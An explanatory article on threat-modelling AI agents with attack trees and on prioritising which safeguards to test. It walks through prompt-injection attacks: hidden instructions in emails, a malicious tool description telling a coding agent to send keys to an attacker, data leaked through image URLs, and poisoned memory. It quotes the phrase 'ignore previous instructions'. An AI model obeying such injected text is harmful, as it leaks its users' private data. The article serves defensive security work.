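# Attack trees for agentic AI systems: choosing which nodes to test and updating the threat model with the results

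## AI agents, the attacks on them, and attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, and the steps that would achieve it are below, split into smaller steps where the detail helps. Security engineers have drawn attack trees for decades, for things such as safes and encrypted email, and some now draw them for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a file store or a database. Many agents read text written by strangers, who can include instructions in it. An attack tree for such an agent shows where a safeguard could stop an attack, which helps the agent's owner decide which safeguards to test.

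### Agents and prompt injection

An agent runs a model in a loop. The model receives text, called its context, and produces more text. A plain chatbot would show this output to a person, but an agent passes it to a program that carries out any tool call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email thread, the model first writes a call to the mail tool. The program fetches the messages and adds them to the context, which the model then uses to work out its next step.

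The developer's instructions, the user's request and emails from strangers all reach the model as one stretch of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of applications built on language models to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits it with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types that text into the prompt, as every contestant did in the hacking competition described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). In indirect injection, the text arrives in content the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

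In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tried it on real products. They found that instructions on a web page, hidden from the user, could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also described an attack on an assistant that can read and send email and access personal data. One incoming message could contain instructions on what data to collect and where to send it. If the message also made the assistant forward the same text, the injection would spread from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

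NIST likens the underlying flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be properly fixed. Developers can pass user input to the database in a form that it will never interpret as a command. A language model has no place for such a barrier because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, regardless of who wrote that text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that developers should work on making attacks rarer and less harmful.

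Defense therefore depends mainly on controls, which are safeguards meant to stop or hinder one step of an attack. Some controls are ordinary code, such as a check against a list of permitted email addresses, and give the same result for the same request every time. Others use a language model to judge whether text looks malicious, and these will miss some attacks. David C prefers the first kind, and prefers limiting what the system can do to filtering what the model reads. Attackers can get past a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", for example, by rewording it in endless ways. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose every tool the stranger could not use. Applied strictly,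 the rule forbids much of what people want an email assistant to do, and anyone who relaxes it depends on the other controls.

### Attack trees

Threat modelling is the usual way to decide which controls a system needs. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes it as a methodical review of a system's design to find and correct security problems. They also acknowledge that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, which is one reason to test one.

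An attack tree is one kind of threat model. Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the technique with a physical safe. Part of his tree looks like this:

```
Open the safe (OR)
├─ Pick the lock
├─ Learn the combination (OR)
│  ├─ Find it written down
│  └─ Get it from the owner (OR)
│     ├─ Bribe the owner
│     └─ Eavesdrop (AND)
│        ├─ Listen to the conversation
│        └─ Get the owner to say the combination
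├─ Cut the safe open
└─ Install it improperly, to open it later
```

Each line is a node. The top node is the root, and a node with nothing below it is a leaf. Under an OR node, the attacker needs only one child, so a burglar who can cut the safe open doesn't need the combination. Under an AND node, the attacker needs every child, so eavesdropping requires both getting the owner to say the combination aloud and listening at the door when it is said. An attack path is a set of steps that together achieve the root goal. Cutting the safe open is a path with one step, and eavesdropping is a path with two.

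Schneier then gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when at least one child is, and an AND node only when all of them are. In his example, the possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since the attacker can choose, and an AND node takes the sum of its children. The cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is a bribe, at $20,000. Suppose the safe's owner pays the person who knows the combination more, which raises the bribe needed to $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs $60,000, because the attacker can use a different method, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to make threats. A defender who considered only the bribe would overestimate the gain as $60,000 instead of $40,000.

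Schneier makes the same point about software with his second example, PGP, a program for encrypting email. The tree for reading a PGP message contains far easier attacks than breaking the encryption, such as recording the victim's keystrokes. Users used to worry about the length of their encryption keys, but a longer key does nothing against those attacks. This analysis covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include in the tree, and Schneier grants that there is always a chance of having forgotten one.

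His tree cannot show the order of steps. This hardly matters for the safe, but many attacks on computers only work in sequence. Order also matters to an analyst who wants to calculate how long an attack takes or how likely a step is once the previous one has succeeded. Several researchers therefore added an ordered AND, at first informally. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defined it as SAND, where the attacker reaches the goal if and only if they reach all the subgoals in a precise order.

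Their example is a file server on which the attacker wants full administrator rights. One way in has three steps. The attacker exploits a flaw in the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted machines, uses that new trust to run commands remotely as an ordinary user, and then exploits a memory bug on the server to become administrator. Each step depends on the one before it. The other way exploits two bugs in the login machinery, and there the order makes no difference. In their notation, with the steps renamed for readability, the tree is:

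OR( SAND( SAND(upload list, run commands), exploit memory bug ), AND(login bug 1, login bug 2) )

Formally, such a tree represents a set of attacks. An OR node collects its children's attacks, an AND node combines them in no fixed order, and a SAND node combines them in sequence. The server's tree therefore contains exactly two attacks, a chain of three steps and a pair of steps in either order. Some analysts read every AND as ordered, though Jhawar and colleagues note that most of the literature seems to disagree, so it is safer to mark the order where it matters.

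### STRIDE, and what a review of single components can miss

Many software teams model threats with STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, set out for product teams at Microsoft. The letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or passing as another user
- tampering with data
- repudiation, where someone can deny an action because no proof of it exists
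- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, where a user gains rights that the system should have withheld

Each has a matching property that the system ought to have. Authentication answers spoofing, for instance, and authorisation answers elevation of privilege.

In the procedure Hernan and colleagues describe, a reviewer divides the system into components, checks each one against the threats that apply to it, adds protections, and repeats until the remaining risk is acceptable. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* briefly describes the same approach. For every data flow in the system diagram, for example, the reviewer asks whether someone could tamper with it, read it or block it. A reviewer can work through such a list without imagining a whole attack. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that individually safe components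 remain safe once joined. They also observe that threats often appear only when someone joins systems into a larger one.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Christian Schneider (2026), a security practitioner (not Bruce Schneier, who popularised attack trees), applies this objection to agents. He imagines a component-by-component review of a company's AI assistant. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system parses and filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the model and its standing instructions, and the tools have permission checks. Every component passes, yet an email can still influence what the assistant retrieves, and the retrieved text can change its plan. The assistant can then call permitted tools in an order that sends private data out of the company. Nobody has forged an identity or broken a login, and each component has worked as designed. He cites EchoLeak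 as a real case, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that needed no click from the victim. He says a component-by-component STRIDE review would have missed this type of attack, while a review of the whole path would have caught it.

The review he imagines is lenient. Under elevation of privilege, the 1999 list already included running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, which comes close to describing prompt injection. Kohnfelder and Garg also knew that an attack can have several steps, each break-in leading to the next. A reviewer with those passages in mind might well have questioned the component that feeds retrieved text to the model. But in a later post, *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, Schneider (2026) blames the naive application of STRIDE to one component at a time, not STRIDE itself. He presents his own approach as an addition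 to traditional threat modelling. The tree records which steps depend on which others, information that a list of components does not include.

### The email assistant

The same post contains the example that the following sections use throughout. A company has an AI assistant that processes email, retrieves internal documents to inform its answers, drafts replies and schedules meetings. The attack also needs a tool that reads files and one that sends mail, so the assistant must have those as well. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When a user asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant reads the email, drops the summary in favour of finding sensitive attachments, and forwards them to the attacker. The assistant is hypothetical. Schneider divides the attack into five steps and gives each at least one control:

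| Step | What has to happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payload (the hidden instructions) survives ingestion of the email | Content scanning for text that looks like instructions |
| 2 | The assistant retrieves the payload into its context | Provenance tagging and a trust filter |
| 3 | The assistant's planning shifts to the attacker's goal | Goal-lock classifier |
| 4 | The assistant selects the file-access tool | Tool scope restriction |
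| 5 | The assistant sends the data to an outside recipient | Outbound allow-list and human approval |

Provenance tagging labels each piece of text with its origin, so that the trust filter can hold back suspicious text from untrusted sources. The goal-lock compares the assistant's plan with the task the user gave it and raises an alarm when the two diverge. Schneider expects the goal-lock to use a language model as its classifier, so it will sometimes be wrong. Tool scope restriction limits which tools each task can use, so a request to summarise email should never open the file store. The outbound allow-list limits where data can go, and a person must approve each email to an outside address.

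Schneider numbers the steps but doesn't state the logic that joins them. In his account, the attack works only if all five steps succeed in order, so they form a single ordered AND under the goal of stealing the attachments. He calls this a simplified attack path. A fuller tree would also have OR branches, because a poisoned document in the company's files could bring in the same instructions as an email. On the path as drawn, one control that never failed would be enough to protect the attachments, but none of the five controls can be assumed to be that reliable until someone has tested it.

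The method built on this tree is a cycle. A team builds the tree and selects the nodes whose controls most need testing, based on their place in the tree and the kind of control. It then attacks each chosen control directly, assuming the earlier steps of the attack have succeeded. Schneider calls this a micro attack simulation. The team traces each result through the tree to see which attack paths it opens or closes, fixes what failed, and revises the tree, labelling each node to show how far its control has been checked. The cycle starts again when the system changes, such as when it gets a new model or tool. Schneider, who gives the fullest account of the method, sells workshops that teach it and so has a commercial interest in it.

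## How a tree is built for an AI agent and rated before any test

In the email assistant's tree, sending the attachments to an outside recipient is an attack step, and the outbound allow-list is a control against it. A tester also needs a control assertion, a testable statement of what the control should block and under which conditions. For the allow-list, the assertion might be that the mail tool refuses every message to an address outside the approved list, even when the assistant's context contains instructions to send one, and a single such message getting through would disprove it.

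Schneider has the team write down the assertion and the criteria for success and failure before each test. In an earlier set of slides, *Micro Attack Simulations*, Schneider advised teams to define validation steps for their controls and use them later as test instructions.

The wording of an assertion matters because a control can cover less than its name suggests. One of Schneider's examples is pinning, a control for agents that use tools from outside suppliers. When someone approves a tool, the software stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's description and input format, and checks that hash at every call. Pinning can therefore meet the assertion "Pinning detects any later change to the description or input format." The assertion "Pinning stops suppliers from changing a tool after approval" is false, because a supplier can change what the tool does without changing its description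 or input format, which leaves the hash the same. Other controls, such as limits on the tool's network access, have to deal with changed behaviour.

### Choosing the root

Schneider considers the root the hard part of a tree. A vague root such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to equally vague branches, and people in the workshop end up listing every control they have heard of. He therefore writes each root as an "evil user story". Software teams often describe a feature in one sentence that names a type of user, what that user wants and why. The evil version has the same three parts, which Schneider calls persona, goal and impact. The analyst uses the persona to identify where the attack starts, the goal to build the first level of the tree, and the impact to rate the risk later.

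Schneider takes the idea of an unwanted persona from the software engineer Jane Cleland-Huang, who proposed describing a system's unwelcome users as carefully as its legitimate ones. He extends it to the agents themselves. For each agent, the team records which tools and data it can reach, what privileges it has, and which trust boundaries it sits on. The team then considers how the agent might go rogue, or how an attacker might hijack it and turn it against its user. In his experience, teams forget the hijacked agent, which can do damage while working as designed.

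He finds the branches by following a concrete scenario through five areas of the system: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. In each area, the team asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed. Each thing that could go wrong becomes a candidate node, with its control attached.

His worked example is a coding assistant that reaches its tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The persona is someone who publishes a malicious tool server. This person wants the developer's agent to hand over its credentials, in order to push backdoored code under the developer's name. Slightly reworded, the tree is:

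```
Steal the developer's credentials, to deploy backdoored code (AND)
├─ Developer installs a malicious tool server that looks harmless
├─ Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR)
│  ├─ The tool's description contains them
│  └─ Someone alters a legitimate tool after its approval
├─ The server has access to the credential stores
└─ The agent can make network calls to the attacker's address
```

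In the scenario behind the tree, the tool looks up software packages. Its description tells the agent to send the user's keys to the attacker's domain to "check credentials" before answering any question about a package. The agent reads the description when it chooses a tool, sends the keys, and then answers the question correctly, so the developer notices nothing.

Schneider says he simplified this tree for the post, and taken literally, it has a mistake. One branch covers a legitimate tool that someone alters after approval, but the AND at the top also requires the developer to have installed a server that was malicious from the start. The tree therefore has no complete path for an attacker who takes over an honest server, although that attack is just as real. The installation step should be only under the first branch of the OR. Such mistakes are easy to miss in a drawing, and they matter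 once someone uses the tree for calculations.

### Starting from what the owner could lose

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts with the damage to the business and works back to the people or events that could cause it. It adapts NIST's general guide to risk assessment. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) also puts harms, such as leaked patient records in a healthcare system, at the root.

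Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate MATRA on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer runs a fictional online booking platform alone and uses the agent for everyday work. The developer gives it instructions through Telegram, and the agent also reads and answers customers' emails. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages, store long-term memories and query the live database of customer records, bookings and invoices. The scenario follows OpenClaw's documented features and default settings.

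For the system analysis, the analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting. OpenClaw's list has seven, including the database, the agent's memory and the platform's customers. Customers count as an asset because an attacker who controls the agent could send them fraudulent messages in the developer's name.

**Impact assessment.** The analyst decides which threat sources have both a motive and a way in. For OpenClaw, four remain: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents. The owner then judges how badly the business would suffer if one of these sources broke the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. "Low" means limited harm and an easy recovery, and "High" means major disruption or loss and a slow, perhaps impossible recovery. The analyst turns these judgments into impact scenarios,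 each naming an asset and a specific harm. OpenClaw has nine scenarios, eight with a High impact.

**Tree construction.** Each impact scenario becomes a root. Below it are the objectives that an attack must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each objective, and finally the vectors, which are the concrete forms a technique can take in this system. The analyst picks techniques from public catalogues of attacks on language models and finds vectors by following the data flow diagram. In the OpenClaw case, every scenario has two objectives and needs both. Part of the tree for stolen customer records looks like this:

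```
Customer records stolen (AND)
├─ Manipulate the agent (OR)
│  ├─ Hidden instructions in a support email
│  └─ (other injection routes)
└─ Get the data out (OR)
   ├─ The agent runs a command that uploads it
   ├─ The agent emails it
   ├─ The agent puts it in the address of an image in a Telegram reply
   └─ The agent puts it in the address of a link in a Telegram reply
```

The image is more dangerous than the link because the Telegram app fetches images automatically, and that request sends the data to the attacker's server. The link sends nothing until the user clicks it.

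**Likelihood.** The analyst judges each vector's capability fit and residual success likelihood. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill the vector demands. For a low-capability attacker, the fit is High if the vector takes little skill, Moderate if it takes moderate skill, and Low if it takes a lot. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite existing controls, and it is High where no control applies. A lookup table combines the two judgements into one likelihood for the vector.

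To carry these ratings to the root, the analyst takes the highest likelihood among the vectors for each objective, since an attacker will choose the easiest. The analyst then takes the lowest likelihood among the objectives, since the attack needs all of them, and multiplies it by the impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. The maximum risk is 9, and a scenario with a High impact scores at least 3 however good its controls are.

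### The OpenClaw scores

Van hamme and colleagues work through three of the scenarios, and all three involve the database:

| Scenario | Threat source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen (IS6) | Malicious customer | Default | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox, email allow-list, output sanitisation | Low | 3 |
| Booking platform disrupted (IS5) | Competitor | Default | High | 9 |
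| | | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted (IS8) | Accident | Default | Moderate | 6 |
| | | Read-only database access | Low | 3 |

In the theft scenario, a customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a sealed container with no network access, so they can't upload the customer records. However, the agent's messaging tool runs outside the container. The agent can still email the records or put them in an image URL, and the likelihood of getting the data out stays High. To lower it, the developer has to both restrict who the agent can email and strip suspicious URLs from its replies. The likelihood of manipulating the agent stays High with or without these controls, because reading customers' emails is the agent's job.

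The sandbox closes one vector, but the score doesn't change because it is based on the highest likelihood, which is the same whether one easy vector is open or five are. Van hamme and colleagues recognize this and recommend looking at all feasible vectors as well as the easiest one.

In the disruption scenario, the developer asks the agent to read a web page. Instructions on the page make the agent run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which uses up the database's capacity and takes the platform down. Time limits, a cost check before each query and a cap on connections reduce the risk to 3. The sandbox wouldn't help, since the agent needs database access to do its work.

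The corruption scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent leaves out the condition "unpaid". It cancels paid bookings too, customers receive false notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also list a control that keeps the feature by having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent.

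Some of these scores are less certain than they look in the table. The lookup table appears to give a Moderate likelihood when a vector's capability fit is High and its residual likelihood is Low, but the reported likelihood with the controls in place is Low for both theft and disruption. The figures are consistent if the capability fit was only Moderate. That is plausible for the customer, whose low capability would be a Moderate fit for any vector that takes moderate skill. The competitor has moderate capability, so its fit would be Moderate only if running an expensive query took a lot of skill, which seems doubtful. If the fit was High, the remaining risk is 6, not 3.

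The corruption scenario has a different problem, because MATRA rates an accident as if it were an attack. The owner rated accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, but MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact across all threat sources. With the owner's rating for accidents, the risk would be 4 by default and 2 with read-only access.

All the ratings are judgements by the owner or the analyst. Nobody sent the malicious email or counted how often the agent obeyed it, so the fall from 9 to 3 is a forecast of the controls' effect. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this. They use coarse scales, record every node's rating so that others can challenge it, and suggest that results from attack tests could improve the ratings. Schneider calls a tree without such results a hypothesis.

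### Probabilities instead of grades

An analyst who prefers numbers can give each step a probability. If the steps are independent, the standard rules are:

- AND: multiply the probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: subtract from one the chance that every option fails, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that an email manipulates the OpenClaw agent with probability 0.5, and that each of three ways of getting the data out works with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, so the chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.78, or about 0.39. If the sandbox blocks one of the three, the chance of theft falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 0.32. The MATRA score does not show this reduction.

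MATRA's rule gives 0.4 for the same numbers, both with and without the sandbox. Its result without the sandbox is close to 0.39 only because two errors nearly cancel. The rule takes the highest value at an OR node, which can understate the danger because the node is at least as likely as its most likely child. It takes the lowest value at an AND node, which can overstate the danger because the node is never more likely than its least likely child. In a tree with both kinds of node, the result can be too high or too low. Van hamme and colleagues mention the danger of underestimating risk when several moderate paths interact.

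The OR rule for probabilities fits an attacker who tries every option. For an attacker who gets only one attempt, the right figure is the highest single probability. In an ordered AND, each step's probability must be its chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Schneider also warns against simply multiplying the failure rates of controls, since the same malicious text may get past several of them. Before any test, the inputs are guesses, so a result of 0.39 may have no more evidence behind it than "Moderate", even though it looks more exact.

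### Whether the leaves add up to the goal

Both ways of rating a tree assume that an attacker who completes the right leaves achieves the goal at the root. Mantel and Probst, in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, point out that the usual formal definitions don't establish this. Those definitions, including the one by Jhawar and colleagues, derive the attacks only from the leaves and the logic that joins them, so an analyst could write any goal at the root without changing the attacks.

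Schneider's tool-server tree has this gap. Every condition in the tree is met once the developer has installed the server, the malicious description has reached the agent, the server can read the credential stores, and the network is open. But the agent may still ignore the instructions in the description, and then the theft fails. The tree needs another node for the agent obeying them. The email assistant's tree treats the change in the assistant's planning as a separate step with its own control.

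Mantel and Probst propose that analysts settle three matters before they call an attack successful:

- **Purity:** whether other actions may happen between the steps of the attack. An attacker might steal an encryption key, only for the system to replace its keys before the attacker can use it. The attacker has then carried out the planned steps without reaching the goal.
- **Persistence:** whether the goal must hold once or permanently. A thief needs to have the money only once, even if they spend it later. Someone who wants a system's master key may need to keep it through every update.
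- **Causality:** how closely the result must follow from the attack. The most lenient option counts an attack as successful even if the goal was already met before it began. The strictest requires the goal to be met immediately after the attack's last action.

They offer three options for purity, two for persistence and four for causality, which gives 24 possible definitions of success. They don't recommend one for every case. For the theft of attachments, one successful transfer is enough, so the goal doesn't have to persist. Causality matters more, because if an employee had already sent the same file to the same person, finding it in that person's inbox wouldn't prove that the assistant had sent it.

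They also hold that the leaves of an attack tree should be actions by the attacker. They suggest the term "exploit tree" for a tree whose leaves include actions by the system or by other people. The formal rules are the same for both, so the distinction mainly helps analysts see who does what. By this definition, most trees for AI agents are exploit trees. In the email example, the attacker only writes and sends a message, and the assistant carries out the remaining steps.

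### Poisoned memory and accidents

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, which lets an attack begin in one session and do its damage in another. Suppose a malicious email plants a false entry in an assistant's memory on Monday. On Thursday, during an unrelated task, the assistant reads the entry and forwards a contract to the attacker. An ordered AND can represent this:

SAND(email plants the entry, entry survives until a later session, assistant retrieves it, assistant forwards the contract)

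The entry's survival must be a node because the attack fails if someone clears the memory on Tuesday. The node also gives the analyst a place to attach a control. Schneider suggests allowing only explicit, audited updates to long-term memory, which makes the entry harder to plant. He also suggests starting each customer's session with a clean context, which makes the entry harder to retrieve.

The success criteria need to allow for the delay between the attacker's last action, Monday's email, and the theft on Thursday. The assistant does plenty of other work in between, so the strictest option for causality, which requires the theft to follow the attacker's last action immediately, would count the attack as a failure. An analyst who tests the assistant for only one session would also wrongly count it as a failure. Even in a correct tree, the ordered AND shows only one theft, although one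 planted entry could cause a theft in every later session.

In the OpenClaw case, poisoned memory is a separate impact scenario, with its impact rated Moderate. If the poisoned entry later leads to the theft of customer records, that harm belongs to a different root, whose impact is rated High. The analyst therefore also has to list poisoned memory under the theft scenario, as one way to manipulate the agent.

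Accidents are harder to fit into a notation built around attackers. Schneider says a story with no persona is usually a worry, not a threat. The agent that cancelled paid bookings had no attacker behind it, and it was neither rogue nor hijacked. His template would probably leave this scenario out, although the damage could be serious.

MATRA includes it with two changes. The objective "manipulate the agent" becomes "unexpected behaviour by the model", and an estimate of how often such behaviour occurs replaces capability fit. The AND still makes sense because the agent must both write a wrong query and have permission to run it. The likelihood can't exceed the estimated frequency of the mistake, even when no control would prevent it. This cap keeps the corruption scenario's risk at 6. The ordinary lookup table would have raised its likelihood to High and its risk to 9.

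Taking the highest likelihood among alternatives is harder to justify for accidents than for attacks. An attacker looks for the easiest way in, but nobody chooses which mistake happens, and each possible mistake adds to the total risk. The OR formula suits accidents better. If an agent could corrupt the records through three independent kinds of mistake, each with a 2% chance of happening in a month, the chance of at least one that month is about 5.9%, while taking the highest single value would give 2%.

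## Which nodes deserve a test

A tree for a real agent can have dozens of controls, and each test takes time. Schneider uses six criteria to choose which nodes to test. For the email assistant, he would test three of the five: the trust filter on retrieved text (node 2), the goal-lock (node 3) and the two controls on outgoing mail (node 5). He suggests starting where several paths meet and where a path has only one control, because tests there give the most information. He doesn't explain how to choose between nodes that meet different criteria, and each of the six can mislead.

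### The six criteria

Several attack paths can pass through the same control, which Schneider calls a convergence point. His example is node 2, where malicious emails, poisoned documents and compromised responses from other services all go through the same retrieval pipeline, so one test of the trust filter covers all three routes. But the test covers only the input types that testers include, and a filter that handles emails well may miss the same instructions in a PDF. In some agents, tool call results also go straight into the context without passing through retrieval. The tree would then show one shared node where the software has two routes, and testers could wrongly conclude from a good filter result that both are protected.

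Schneider says teams must test any single point of failure, meaning a control that is the only barrier on a path, because nothing else would stop the attack if it failed. This is good advice when the team trusts the control. But sometimes the only barrier is the model's own tendency to ignore instructions in emails, which is well known to fail sometimes. The team will then want a second barrier whatever the exact failure rate, and would do better to spend the time building it than testing the first.

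Controls that use a language model, such as the goal-lock, fail to stop some share of attacks, called the bypass rate. Nobody can find this rate by reading the code, so Schneider wants repeated tests. The team may then neglect controls made of ordinary code, which can also fail. An allow-list treats the same input the same way every time, so a configuration mistake causes the same error every time. For example, an entry that permits every address at a large free email provider would admit any attacker who opens an account there, and one test message would reveal the mistake.

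Teams often claim that two controls back each other up, as the allow-list and human approval do at node 5. Schneider advises checking whether the backup stops what the main control misses, which a team can't learn by repeating one kind of attack on both. He would test the allow-list by sending data through permitted domains, and the approval screen by checking whether a reviewer could recognise a hijacked email. The criterion misleads when two controls only appear to back each other up. In the OpenClaw case, the email allow-list and the output sanitisation both keep customer records from leaving, but the first covers emails and the second Telegram replies. Neither can make up for the other, so the team should treat each as a single point of failure.

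Another criterion is to test places where one party acts with another's authority. Schneider lists handoffs between agents, connections to outside tools, and "confused deputies", which are programs that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. A permission check there can correctly identify the requester and still allow a request that the user never wanted. However, an agent uses its owner's or user's authority in nearly every tool call, so a team that followed this criterion strictly would test nearly every tool, including simple ones such as a weather lookup.

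### The weakest child of an AND node

The remaining criterion concerns AND nodes, where the attack continues only if every child succeeds, so blocking any one child closes the path. Schneider gives this as the reason to test the weakest child, but it applies equally to every other child. A failed test is also weak evidence that the whole attack would succeed. If the content scanner at node 1 lets the malicious email through, the attacker still has to get past the controls at four more nodes.

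The advice is also ambiguous. Most readers will probably take "weakest child" to mean the child with the weakest control, but it could also mean the step where the attacker is most likely to fail, which has the strongest control. A team that read it the second way would run almost the opposite test.

On the usual reading of the criterion, the team tests the control whose result it can best predict, one that it expects to fail and that probably will. Such a test can still be useful if a good result would change the team's plans, for instance by letting it drop a more expensive control further along the path. Otherwise the team only confirms what it already believed. The criterion also can't narrow the choice among the email assistant's five nodes until the team has some way to compare them, because all five are children of a single AND.

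### Tests that could change a decision

More generally, a test is worth running if a possible result would change a decision, and the team can skip it otherwise. The decision might be whether to release the agent, remove a tool, add a control or run a longer test.

The team can also skip a test if it would fix the control anyway. Schneider imagines an approval screen that asks a person to approve an outside email without showing what led the assistant to write it. Anyone can see from the screen that it gives the reviewer too little information, so the team can redesign it without first measuring how many bad emails reviewers approve.

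To apply the criterion, a team has to work out how far each test result could change the probability at the root. For each of the email assistant's five steps, the table below gives the probability that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps succeeds. These probabilities are invented, except for the 0.15, which is the bypass rate Schneider assumes for the goal-lock in his hypothetical example. The last column gives the attacker's chance of completing the whole path if the control at that step has no effect.

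| Step | Control | Chance of getting past it | Whole path if this control does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content scanning | 0.9 | 0.045% |
| 2 | Provenance tagging and trust filter | 0.5 | 0.081% |
| 3 | Goal-lock | 0.15 | 0.27% |
| 4 | Tool scope restriction | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 5 | Allow-list and human approval | 0.3 | 0.14% |

If the steps are independent, multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.04%, or about one success in 2,500 attempts. Removing content scanning, the weakest control, would hardly change that figure, but removing the tool restriction, the strongest, would make an attack fifty times as likely to succeed. The low estimate therefore depends mostly on the control that the team trusts most, which can be the most important one to test if nobody has tested it.

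Suppose the company will release the assistant if fewer than 1% of attempts would succeed. Only the test of the tool restriction could then reverse the decision by itself, and only if the restriction failed about half the time. If the restriction held, at least three of the other controls would have to fail completely before the path reached 1%. With a stricter limit of 0.1%, more tests could each reverse the decision. The path would reach that limit if the bypass rate were about 5% for the tool restriction, 37% for the goal-lock, or 74% for the pair of controls at step 5.

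### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have long used a similar calculation on fault trees, which show how the failures of components combine to make a system fail. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), a paper on analysing such trees, defines the Birnbaum importance of a component as the probability of system failure if the component has failed, minus the probability if it hasn't. For a step in an attack tree, this becomes:

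B = P(root | step succeeds) − P(root | step fails)

On a path that needs every step, the second term is zero, so the last column of the table also gives each step's Birnbaum importance. Any change in a step's probability changes the root's probability by B times as much. For example, if the tool restriction's bypass rate rose from 0.02 to 0.12, the path's probability would rise by 0.1 × 2.0%, or 0.2 percentage points.

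A step is less important when the attacker has alternatives to it. In the earlier illustration for OpenClaw (0.5 for manipulating the agent, 0.4 for each of three ways out), the manipulation has an importance of 0.78, while each way out has an importance of only 0.18 because an attacker who finds one closed still has two others.

*Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) uses the same difference to rank the starting nodes of attack graphs, which are networks of attack steps with probabilities. It also describes a slower method, in which the analyst varies one node's probability evenly between 0 and 1 and observes how widely the goal's probability spreads. In the invented example, the goal's probability would range from 0 to 2.0% for the tool restriction but only from 0 to 0.045% for content scanning, so both methods give the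 same ranking.

Shared nodes need care because a calculation that works up from the leaves can count them twice. Suppose malicious text can reach the goal by two paths. Both go through the same filter, which the text has a 15% chance of bypassing, and each then needs a further step that works half the time. Each path has a 7.5% chance of success, and the OR rule combines them into 14.4%. But if the filter stops the text, it closes both paths, so the correct figure is 0.15 × (1 − 0.5²), or about 11.3%.

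*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga) gives a general method for trees with shared nodes. For a small tree with one shared node, a team can calculate the root twice, once assuming the attacker gets past the node and once assuming the attacker is stopped there, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each case. The difference between the two results is the node's Birnbaum importance. The paper also proves that the simple calculation remains correct if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. MATRA combines grades by taking the highest or lowest, which meets this condition, so shared nodes don't distort its scores.

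Birnbaum importance leaves out both how likely a control is to fail and the company's limit. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) extends the second objection to importance measures in general, arguing that they can't show whether an event would change the overall decision. The paper combines importance, the acceptable level of risk and the value of information in one measure, and applies it to a coolant accident in a nuclear test reactor.

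### The value of information

The value of information is the benefit of learning an uncertain fact before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Schlaifer (1959) with measuring it as an expected gain in money, and Howard (1967) with defining it as the most one should pay to learn the fact. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because it gives an amount as well as a ranking. For example, an engineer can conclude that removing the uncertainty about one factor is worth 5,000 euros.

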